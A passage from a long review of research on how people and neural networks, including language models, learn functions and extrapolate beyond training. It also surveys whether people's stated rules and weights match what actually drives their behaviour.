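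which is a weighted sum of the trained answers. (With noisy examples, the modeller adds the noise to the diagonal of K.) A kernel that falls off with distance gives similarity-based learning much like ALM's. Lucas and colleagues show that any set of expectations about the coefficients of a formula, provided they follow bell curves, has a kernel that yields the same predictions. The reverse also holds, although the formula may need infinitely many terms.

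This allowed them to combine both kinds of learning in one model. The model starts with four kinds of function: rising lines, falling lines, quadratics, and smooth curves of any other shape. Their initial probabilities are in the proportions 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01. The first two figures come from the chains of learners described earlier, while the other two reflect only the order of difficulty found in earlier experiments. The model then updates the probabilities based on the examples.

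The model's answer at x = 90 depends on the final probabilities of the candidate functions. If the quadratic gets all the probability, the answer is about 77. The best straight line through the forty-one symmetrical examples is flat, so a learner restricted to straight lines would answer about 198.

On the students' quadratic extrapolations, the version with all four kinds of function correlated at only 0.51 with people's average answers, against 0.96 for EXAM. An extended version, which sorts the examples into groups and gives each group its own function, also reached 0.96. A new example joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, and always has some chance of starting a new one. The extended model also produces the divided answers that Kalish and the others found, although Lucas and colleagues had individual data from only twelve of those participants.

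These correlations make every model look more accurate than it is, because they measure whether the predictions have the right shape and ignore constant errors. A model that answered 50 units too high everywhere would score as well as one that was exactly right. The comparison also favors EXAM, whose settings were tuned to each function separately, while Lucas and colleagues used the same Gaussian process settings for all three functions.

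Lucas and colleagues' model describes which answers are reasonable given certain expectations. They do not claim that people carry out these calculations, and they allow that the mind might reach the same answers through something like EXAM or hypothesis testing. The reports "I use this quadratic" and "I combine these remembered answers with these weights" predict the same behaviour if the formula and the weights correspond. Someone who only wants a forecast can therefore accept either report, even if it misdescribes what went on in the learner's head. But a person is unlikely to volunteer the second report, and the equivalence does not show that an exemplar learner could produce the first.

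### Where a learner's expectations come from

Lucas and colleagues chose the four kinds of function themselves, guided by earlier experiments. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) instead tried to infer people's expectations from their extrapolations. They argue that averaging over people erases much of the structure in the data, so they used individual responses. If several people extrapolate from the same examples, the way their answers vary together across inputs gives an estimate of the kernel behind them.

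In one experiment, 40 people continued a sawtooth and a staircase, shapes whose sharp corners and jumps standard Gaussian processes handle badly. Wilson and colleagues sorted the sawtooth responses into three groups, and people in one group continued the sawtooth pattern. Samples from the kernel estimated for that group also continued it, whereas a flexible standard kernel fitted only to the examples soon fell back to a flat default. For the staircase, some people continued the steps and others drew rapid ups and downs. People can evidently extrapolate shapes that EXAM's single straight line would miss. The method assumes that members of a group share one set of expectations, which Wilson and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely correct.

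An estimated kernel also describes how someone generalizes, but the description comes from an observer. The people who continued the sawtooth may have been able to say "it goes up slowly and drops, over and over," but they could not have reported the table of correlations that Wilson and colleagues used to reproduce their answers.

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, asked whether people's expectations might come from everyday problems. They had a language model invent about 10,000 prediction tasks, such as estimating weight from calories eaten, and generate the data for them. About 75% of the relations were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the linear relations were increasing and passed close to zero. They then trained a neural network on these tasks until it could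 learn a new function in context.

The network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones and had more trouble with cyclic functions than with others. When trained on a straight line, it also gave answers that were too low outside the training range, especially below that range, as people do. EXAM needed poorly learned end points to produce this error, but in the network a bias toward lines that pass near zero seems to be enough.

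Jagadish and colleagues also compared the network with people who had drawn curves through 24 scatter plots. When the points filled only the middle of the plot, so that people had to extrapolate, the network's average squared error against their drawings was 0.022. A similar network trained on Lucas and colleagues' hand-made list of expectations had an error of 0.042. This is good evidence that the invented tasks capture people's expectations better than the list does, but weaker evidence that those expectations come from the world. A language model learns from what people write, so its tasks may reflect which relations people notice or find natural. Jagadish and colleagues compared the tasks with real datasets, but people had also chosen what to measure in those. Lucas and colleagues had warned that any census of functions would carry the biases of whoever conducted it.

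Nobody gave this network a list of candidate formulas, and unlike EXAM, it has no separate step for drawing a line. The researchers inferred its inductive biases by giving it examples and observing how it extrapolated. They never asked it to state a rule or trained it to do so, since its only output was a number.

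## When people can say what rule they are using

Unlike that network, a person can be asked what rule they are using. Their answer will predict their behaviour if it draws on the knowledge that produces the behaviour, or if it happens to match that knowledge. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often either is true, mostly using evidence from everyday choices and judgements.

### Explanations that an outsider could have given

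*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's reports. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the one they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

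An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows compared reports with actual influences in more detail. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five factors: whether the file showed that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her later. Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then reported how the factors had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

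Nisbett and Bellows calculated each factor's actual effect by comparing the average ratings of readers who had encountered it with those of readers who had not. They then correlated the readers' average reports with these effects and with the observers' guesses.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
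| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were almost perfectly accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence but could not identify what had influenced their other ratings. The observers were accurate and inaccurate about the same ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had applied a theory about what makes people seem intelligent or likeable, rather than remembering how they reached their ratings. The observers used the same theory because both groups had learned it from their shared culture. The theory works for intelligence because the culture has fairly clear rules for what counts as a sign of it.

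When people explain their behaviour with a shared theory, their reports will be wrong wherever their behaviour departs from that theory, and an outsider could have given the same explanation without asking them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report should be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

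The correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each one is based on only five factors and compares group averages. No reader rated the applicant both with and without the spilled coffee, so the experiment cannot show whether any particular reader was right about herself. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objects to the comparison with observers. A reader who noticed herself weighing the credentials would give the same answer as an observer who guessed that credentials matter, so their agreement does not show that the reader lacked access to her own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate. For example, they had not interrupted anyone in the middle of a judgement.

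### What people were attending to at the time

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that psychologists can predict which reports will be accurate. In their model, people can reliably report information that they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only has to put that information into words. Someone who is asked about something they never attended to has to infer an answer. On this account, Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked for information that people never had.

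The timing and wording of the question also matter. Memories of single trials fade over a long session, and repeated steps often become automatic, which leaves less to report. A person who is then asked "How did you do these tasks?" may piece together a general description from whichever trials come to mind. The same can happen when a function learner is asked for the rule after 200 trials, though the answer may still be accurate if the learner knowingly used one procedure throughout.

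Ericsson and Simon give more weight to specific answers. Someone asked whether they solved a problem using subgoals can say yes without remembering any. If they immediately describe a particular subgoal that fits the problem and the other evidence, it is harder to explain how they could do so without remembering it. By the same reasoning, "past 70 it drops about three for each step" is better evidence that someone was using a rule than "I looked for a pattern."

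Asking earlier, during training, can affect the learning itself. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes an experiment in which people saw pairs of pictures and later took a test of which had gone together. They appeared to know 18% of the pairings, compared with 77% when the experimenters had also questioned people during learning. A function learner who has to state a rule halfway through training might likewise start looking for one. The rule might then predict the learner's answers well, but only because the question had changed how the learner approached the task.

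### Controlling a system without being able to describe it

Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained single judgements. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people who were learning a rule from feedback. In one of their tasks, the learner runs a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of the workforce on each trial. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, then

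Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁,

where both quantities stay between 1 and 12. On about two thirds of trials, the program also moves the output up or down by one. The learner tries to produce 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counts as a success. The rule is hard to find because the same workforce has different effects at different times. After an output of 6,000 tons, 800 workers produce 10,000, but after an output of 10,000 they produce only 6,000.

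Practice made people better at controlling systems like this one but no better at answering questions about them. When Berry and Broadbent explained the rule to some participants between two sets of trials, those participants answered more questions correctly but controlled the system no better than the others. In one experiment, the people who controlled the system best were significantly worse at answering questions. Many psychologists took such results as evidence of two kinds of learning, one of which produces skill but no knowledge that a person can report.

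Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation for why good controllers answered questions poorly. The questions could be about any of the 144 combinations of previous output and new workforce, but to steer the factory, a person needs to know only one suitable workforce for each of the twelve possible outputs. Someone who has already reached the target needs to know even less, because 900 workers will keep the output between 8,000 and 10,000 tons, apart from the random changes. Good controllers therefore see few of the combinations, while poor controllers may see many.

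Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for 60 trials and then predict its output in 12 situations. The students got 5 right on average, where guessing would have given about 3. The researchers expected better controllers to have met fewer combinations, and people who had met more combinations to answer more questions correctly. Across this and a second experiment, they found this pattern, but only under certain conditions. For a good controller, then, many of the questions concerned situations outside the training range. A person who failed to answer them might still have been able to describe what they did near the target.

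The effect of instruction needs a different explanation, because the instructed participants had a correct rule and did not benefit from it. Shanks and St. John suggest that people control such a system by remembering which response worked in which situation, and that being told the equation does not give them those memories. If so, these participants could state the target rule even though their behaviour did not come from it.

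### Asking for the knowledge that people used

Shanks and St. John set two conditions for concluding that someone has learned something unconsciously. Under the information criterion, the researcher has to ask for the knowledge that guides the person's behaviour, which may not be the target rule. Under the sensitivity criterion, the question has to bring out all the relevant knowledge the person is conscious of, or at least as much of it as the behavioural test does.

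In an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, a participant who could state only part of a rule would have been scored as not knowing it. People pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen a target had appeared in. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. Over 4,608 sets, people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rule, so they had evidently learned something about the rule. Nobody could state any of the rules, but the researchers accepted a report only if it gave all four earlier positions and the position that followed.

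Shanks and St. John point out that trial 6 was informative by itself. If the target was in quarter A on that trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. Someone who had noticed only this pattern could prepare for A or D and be right two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. That would be enough to speed up many responses, but a person who described the pattern exactly would have scored zero. Lewicki and colleagues did not ask about such fragments, so their results don't show whether anyone could have reported one.

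In other cases, people have a complete rule that differs from the experimenter's. In several experiments of the 1950s, people said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured approval after every plural noun. People began to produce more plural nouns but could not say what earned the approval. Dulany showed in 1961 that they were following a rule of their own, staying in the same category as the previous word. A person who had won approval for "emeralds" might go on to "rubies", which is also plural. The two rules differ on "tables", a plural outside the category, and "jade", a singular within it, and there the speaker's own rule would better predict the next word.

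A partial rule can also predict errors that the correct rule would not. In Reber's 1967 experiment, people memorized letter strings generated by an artificial grammar, a set of rules for ordering letters. They then judged 79% of 44 new strings correctly but could not state the grammar. Later work suggests that such learners mostly remember short groups of letters. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson trained people on strings divided into groups, then tested them on ungrammatical strings. People wrongly accepted half of the strings that put familiar groups in a forbidden order, but only 26% of those that broke up the groups. Someone who said "I go by whether the bits look familiar" would have predicted fairly well these mistakes, which the grammar would not predict.

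The sensitivity criterion matters because people can often recognize or complete what they do not think to mention. Dienes and colleagues found that people showed more knowledge of a grammar when choosing which letter could come next than when freely describing what they had learned. Mathews and colleagues interrupted people during training to have them explain how to pick out grammatical strings, and other people then tried to use these explanations. The people given the explanations did worse than the people who had been trained, so the explanations had left something out.

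Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had yet satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. That conclusion gives little reason to expect a stated rule to predict behaviour. If a person reveals part of their knowledge only when given the right prompt, the rule they volunteer omits that part, whether or not they were conscious of it. Shanks and St. John also accept that what people do often differs from what they report.

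### Stated weights and fitted weights

Policy capturing avoids some of these problems by asking about a fixed list of factors. A researcher has someone judge many cases that differ on those factors, then estimates from the judgements how much weight each factor had. The person also states how much weight they gave each factor, and the researcher compares the two sets of weights. Researchers have since made the same comparison with finetuned language models.

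Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971. Most involved clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality scores or stockbrokers assessing shares, and the reviewers found serious discrepancies between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson found it more striking that almost all the studies showed some agreement. They attributed it to training, since stockbrokers learn which indicators ought to matter and could list them without assessing any shares. To test this explanation, they suggested asking stockbrokers what weights a colleague would use. If their answers predicted the colleague's judgements as well as the colleague's own report did, that report would show no special self-knowledge.

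Few people followed up such suggestions. Johansson (2006) complained in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that everybody seemed to return to Nisbett and Wilson's paper but hardly anybody tried to improve on it. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) have now run a large version of the comparison in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used to decide.

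Researchers in the early studies assumed that everyone multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, and found that only 40% of people used the full calculation. When the fitted weights allowed for shortcuts, the correlation between each person's stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of this correlation averaged 0.44.

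Part of this success was easy, because about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. When these people were excluded, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the whole combination of shortcuts that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

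Morris and colleagues also had observers estimate the weights. Each observer saw all the choices one participant had made and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. This result meets Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test, even though these observers knew far more than Nisbett and Wilson's did. The participants seem to have had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an equally informed outsider could not work out. Carlson (2023) found that people also reported their own motives more accurately than observers did, although with some bias. Those reports also changed appropriately when the experimenters shifted people's preferences.

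These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were on the screen in every trial, and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Ericsson and Simon would expect good reports under those conditions. The attributes did not include whether a home appeared on the left or the right, so someone could report all nine weights correctly and still be unaware of an unlisted influence.

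Accuracy also varied between individuals, from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measures that Morris and colleagues collected reliably identified the accurate people. Those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. The researchers compared the stated weights with choices already made, so their results do not show how well those weights would predict choices between homes very unlike those in the study.

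### Reports of a learned function

Some experiments on controlling a system come close to function learning. In one by Hayes and Broadbent, people tried to get a friendly reply from a simulated person by choosing how friendly to be, on a scale of twelve attitudes from very unfriendly to loving. In one version, the reply was always two steps less friendly than the attitude they had just chosen, give or take one step. People described this rule, the straight line y = x − 2 with a little noise, very accurately. In the other version, the reply depended in the same way on the attitude they had chosen one trial earlier. People learned to control that version too, but described it very poorly. The function was the same in both versions, so a simple formula does not guarantee a good report, because people also have to notice which input it applies to.

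In *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, Sanderson (1989) had people solve equations of unknown form by trial and error. Their performance and their reports did not always improve together. Shanks and St. John describe a related result from Sanderson's work with a simulated transport system, where people got better at controlling the system while the overall accuracy of their reports barely rose. The content of the reports still changed considerably, but people were replacing one wrong idea with another, which an accuracy score could not reflect.

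These studies don't show whether a stated rule predicts extrapolation. Hayes and Broadbent's learners could try all twelve attitudes during training, so the experiments could not test them outside the training range. The graph choices in Said and Fischer's experiments are more relevant, since some people picked a curve that they did not follow in their own predictions, but choosing among six graphs is easier than stating a rule.

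There is better evidence about when a function learner might acquire a rule to report. Brehmer's theory implies that a person's errors should fall suddenly when they hit on the right kind of rule. Averaging across people would hide this, because if twenty people each go from large errors to small ones in a single step, but at different points in training, their average error declines gradually. Anderson and Seow repeated McDaniel and colleagues' experiment and found that some individual learners did improve abruptly. In simulations, models that learn by gradual adjustment could not reproduce these jumps. Byun had also found signs that people switch abruptly from one hypothesis to another between trials.

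A sudden improvement suggests that a learner has found a rule, but doesn't show which one. In Herzog and Goldwater's version of the task, the V and the zigzag both fit every training example, so discovering either could produce the same drop in error. Asking people for their rule at that point could distinguish the two groups before the test. Their extrapolations would then show whether they followed the rule they had stated or fell back on the answer they remembered for the nearest training example.

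## How language models extrapolate

More than one rule may fit all of a neural network's training examples, as was true for the people who learned the V. Networks are easier to study than people because researchers can train hundreds of them on the same examples, test each one on unfamiliar inputs, and look inside it for signs of the rule it learned. Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, though usually far smaller than those models.

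### Equal scores, different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. In training, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, meaning that each closing parenthesis matched an earlier opening one. Every false string had unequal numbers. A network could label all of these correctly either by counting or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree only on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, and the researchers saved these for the test.

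All 270 networks correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings of the training kind. On 1,000 strings on which counting and nesting disagree, 66 networks answered "true" every time, as counting requires, and 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time, as nesting requires. Another 18 followed an unexpected rule, answering "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis. That rule would mislabel about half of the false training strings, so these networks must have handled familiar strings in some other way. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up this rule early in training and learned to suppress it only on strings similar to the training strings.

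The clusters are too loose to fully support Li and colleagues' conclusion that following a rule is all or nothing, since the other 158 networks matched none of the three patterns as closely. Chance also had a large effect. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the examples, could move the score on the disputed strings by more than 90 percentage points, so two developers with the same recipe and data could end up with networks that generalize in opposite ways.

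The researchers used only a network's response to familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. A transformer contains attention heads, components that determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. A string is badly nested if, at some position, more parentheses have closed than opened. In some networks, a head clearly separated such positions from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the disputed strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

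Li and colleagues also tested the prediction on held-out networks. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Prediction based on | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads sensitive to nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
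| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings include the number of layers and how strongly training keeps the weights small. When the results of other networks with the same settings were known, the settings were a better predictor of how a network would turn out than measurements of its internals. For new settings, only the internal measurements helped, and only moderately.

An attention head can predict which rule a network follows without helping the network follow it. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of nesting-sensitive head followed the nesting rule less often, while networks with another type followed it more often. In a second experiment, 79 networks turned English statements into questions. A head that focused on the main auxiliary verb again predicted how the networks treated unfamiliar sentences, but disabling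 it changed almost nothing.

Internal measurements can also fail outside the range on which researchers calibrated them. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes a formula that estimates the number of items in a list from the internal activity of Qwen 32B, a language model. When the researchers fitted the formula on lists of 3 to 10 items, its estimates for lists of 11 to 15 levelled off at about 9.9, and rounding them never gave the right number. When they fitted it on every length but one, it usually got the omitted length right, with more than 70% correct for omitted lengths from 11 to 14. The formula could interpolate but not extrapolate, whether or not the model had counted correctly.

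### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A human reader rejects quaddition because addition is simpler, but a preference for simpler rules does not always lead a network to the target rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to solve problems in steps. One model could read everything it had written so far, while the other solved each subproblem in a separate context containing only that subproblem. If the result of some inner step happens to equal the final answer in every training problem, the model that sees everything can learn to copy that result, which is simpler than learning the calculation.

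A standard result in learning theory explains why good scores give no warning of this. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n randomly drawn examples, and the target rule takes k bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 100-bit target rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is about 0.7%. The copying rule satisfies it too, because it fits the examples and is shorter than the target rule. The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model that read everything in one context matched the model with separate contexts on familiar problems once it had enough data, but its accuracy collapsed when the written working was only modestly longer than in training. The model with separate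 contexts stayed accurate at much greater lengths. Both could have represented the right rule, so the difference came from the text available to each during training.

### Rules and exemplars in networks

Machine learning researchers have also studied psychologists' distinction between rule learners and exemplar learners. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) devised a test in which one feature determines the label and another is a distraction. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple diamond called a "fep", and must then name a green circle. Only colour distinguishes the two examples, so both kinds of learner should choose "dax". If the training examples also include a purple circle called a "fep", a rule learner still goes by colour, but an exemplar learner is less certain because the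 green circle resembles the dax in colour and the new fep in shape.

The drop in accuracy after the extra examples therefore measures how much a learner relies on exemplars. In one experiment, a small network judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the distraction was the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network correctly judged 84% of the test reviews that did. When the word appeared in training only in reviews of the opposite sentiment to those test reviews, accuracy fell to 30.1%, well below chance, so the network was mostly treating "film" as a sign of the wrong sentiment. Networks that classified photographs of faces also tended to do worse after the extra examples, by amounts that depended on the features.

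*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that the same network can pass or fail such a test depending on where it got its information. Transformers leaned strongly towards generalizing from exemplars when the information was in the prompt, and towards rules when training had stored it in the weights. Large models already trained on language were more rule-based with examples in the prompt, perhaps because learning rules helps a model predict language. A finding about how a model generalizes from its prompt may therefore not hold after finetuning on the same examples.

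### Functions shown in a prompt

Continuous functions give a finer measure of what a learner expects than labels do. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew functions at random from Gaussian processes, with kernels that made them either very jagged, like a share price, or smooth. Each prompt contained up to 49 noisy input-output pairs, and the model had to give the output for one more input without explaining its answer.

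The researchers knew the kernel behind each function, so they could use Gaussian process regression with that kernel to estimate a lower bound on any learner's error. They used the nearest-answer rule to estimate the error of a learner that only remembers its examples. Three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, generally did much better than the nearest-answer rule and came close to the lower bound as they saw more examples. The 14-billion model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model was no better than the 14-billion one. Other models did worse. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion weights ever beat the nearest-answer rule, and only occasionally.

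Akata and colleagues inferred what kind of function the models were biased toward by calculating how probable the models' answers would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of one input, the answers were most probable under the roughest kernel and least probable under the smoothest, even when the functions were smooth.

This comparison is biased towards rough kernels whatever the model does. A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty about the next value, so it spreads its probability widely and rarely makes an answer very improbable. When Akata and colleagues replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the smoothest kernel, their method still picked the roughest. After they corrected for this bias by allowing the same extra variation under every kernel, the models' answers in some cases became more probable under smoother kernels. A preference for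 shorter length scales remained, and it is better supported than a preference for jaggedness. It means that the models treated nearby outputs as less closely related than they would be on a slowly changing curve. With three or four inputs instead of one, even the uncorrected method favoured the smoothest kernel.

Further training shifted these expectations. Akata and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, either by having it imitate correct answers or by rewarding answers that were close to correct. Both methods reduced its error on new smooth functions and made its answers more probable under smooth kernels. On rough functions, imitation tended to make the answers less probable than before, but the gains from reward carried over. Two models with similar scores on smooth functions could therefore differ on rough ones.

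The researchers contrast the models' apparent bias towards rough functions with people's preference for smooth and predictable ones. The study could not have shown whether the models share people's bias towards straight lines, because none of its candidate kernels corresponds to a line that continues indefinitely.

Akata and colleagues did not design a test outside the training range. They drew every input from between 0 and 29. A new random input can still fall outside the span of the earlier ones, with probability 2/(n + 1) after n examples, which is 50% after three examples and 4% after 49. The researchers did not analyse these cases separately.

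With the roughest kernel and noise-free examples, only the last example affects answers past the edge of the data, and its influence shrinks by a factor of exp(−d/ℓ) at distance d, where ℓ is the length scale. If ℓ is 8, an answer 8 units past the edge is 37% as far from the average as the last example's answer, and an answer 24 units past is 5% as far. Such a learner would resemble the nearest-answer learner at first and then drift back to the average, without ever following a linear trend.

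*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) shows that a language model's answers need not collapse on large, unfamiliar inputs. The prompt gave two points with inputs between −5 and 5 and said whether the function was a straight line or a bell curve. The model then answered for inputs from 10 to 10,000, one at a time and without writing out any steps. Its answers for straight lines broadly stayed on the line, and its answers for bell curves stayed near zero, as they should. The test covered only six functions, and naming the kind of function removed most of the ambiguity.

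Lei and Cooper found that when the prompt did not name the kind of function, models' predictions often followed a straight line or steadily rose or fell. Some models produced such trends even without examples. These trends are closer to the human pattern and to the mostly linear tasks that a language model generated for Jagadish and colleagues. When the prompt named the wrong family of functions, the predictions moved away from the correct family, even though the examples were unchanged.

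### Failing to learn the rule or failing to produce the answer

A model that answers wrongly outside its training range may have learned a different rule. It may also have learned the right rule but be unable to apply it to unfamiliar values or to output the result. In that case, it might state the rule correctly and still answer wrongly.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They trained transformers from scratch to continue polynomials from examples in the prompt, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. In one test, they kept the inputs in that range but drew the coefficients from wider ranges. Fitting a polynomial by least squares would still give exact answers. The table shows the average squared error for straight lines, along with the error from always answering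 0, which is 4σ²/9 if the coefficients lie between −σ and σ.

| Coefficients between | Standard network | Network without output limit | Always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0.44 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 1.8 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| −5 and 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 11.1 |
| −10 and 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 44.4 |

The standard network rescales its internal values just before it produces an answer, and Naim and colleagues proved that this limits how large the answer can be. But a network trained without that step did no better at continuing lines over the widest ranges. The researchers also multiplied all the example answers in a prompt by a constant, which should multiply the prediction by the same constant. The predictions grew too little, with or without the limit. These networks had evidently not learned a general method for fitting lines, so an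 inability to output large answers cannot explain their errors. Language models write numbers as text, so the limit does not apply to them in the same form.

More varied training can help models generalize. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) also trained transformers on linear functions. As the training functions became more diverse, the networks switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked across the whole space of tasks. Naim and colleagues had tried widening the training range, among other changes, and still found a sharp decline beyond it. Diversity seems to remove some failures of generalization, but it doesn't guarantee success at every scale.

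A test case can require an answer outside the training range even when every input is within its range. *TabularMath* (2026) includes tables of numbers based on school mathematics problems. With 128 training rows, 96.2% of the test answers were larger than any in training, but in 82.3% of the test cases every input was within its training range. A program that searches for formulas got 76.5% of those cases right, and 69.8% of the cases with an input outside its range. A learner that has found the formula loses little accuracy in either situation, whereas always giving the largest training answer was right at most 5.5% of the time.

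The two kinds of failure are harder to separate in a network that Lake and Baroni presented in 2023 as evidence that neural networks can generalize systematically. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a transformer on many small invented languages so that it can learn a new one from examples. In these languages, some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions, such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined the network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. In training, instructions had always produced 2 to 8 discs. The network could learn a new word for repeating a disc 2 to 8 times, less reliably towards 8, but it failed at 1 and 9.

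The network failed outside that range even when the answer was among the examples in its input and it only had to copy that answer. Its failure at 9 is therefore weak evidence about whether it had learned the concept of repetition, because it could not produce nine discs at all. Output length is less likely to explain a second result. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on instructions that never produced four discs, and it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included both shorter and longer outputs. They expect that people would easily handle the missing length, but they did not test this.

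Results on addition are similarly mixed. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports how language models handled sums longer than those they were trained on. The small model SmolLM-135M learned from numbers of up to six digits, written either as plain text or in a format that makes the columns explicit. The much larger Lucie-7B learned from numbers of up to 30 digits, with other help of this kind.

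| Model and format | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain text | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M, explicit columns | 99.30% | 59.27% | 1.47% |
| Lucie-7B, other added structure | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

The column format helped a lot with slightly longer sums, so part of the plain-text failure came from how the model had to handle the digits. But the format did not give the model a rule that kept working as the sums grew longer. Other designs can add much longer numbers, and today's strongest models can work through a long sum in steps or run code, so these figures don't show a limit on language models in general. Still, the plain-text SmolLM is close to a real quadder, since it adds well up to six digits and gets every sum wrong at nine digits or more. Even if it could correctly explain how to carry a digit, that explanation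 would mispredict its answers to those longer sums.

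## Stating a rule learned by finetuning

Most of the networks in these experiments could only output a label or a number. A language model can also answer questions, so researchers can finetune it on only inputs and outputs, then ask it in a new conversation, without the examples, what rule it learned.

### Nineteen functions with meaningless names

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They took 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, x/3 rounded down and the remainder after dividing x by 2, and gave each a random six-letter name. In about half of the 96,000 training examples, a few lines of Python applied one function to a whole number from −99 to 98, and the model had to produce the output. This gave roughly 13 examples for each function and input. The other examples combined functions, for instance by adding two outputs, but used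 only eight of the 19.

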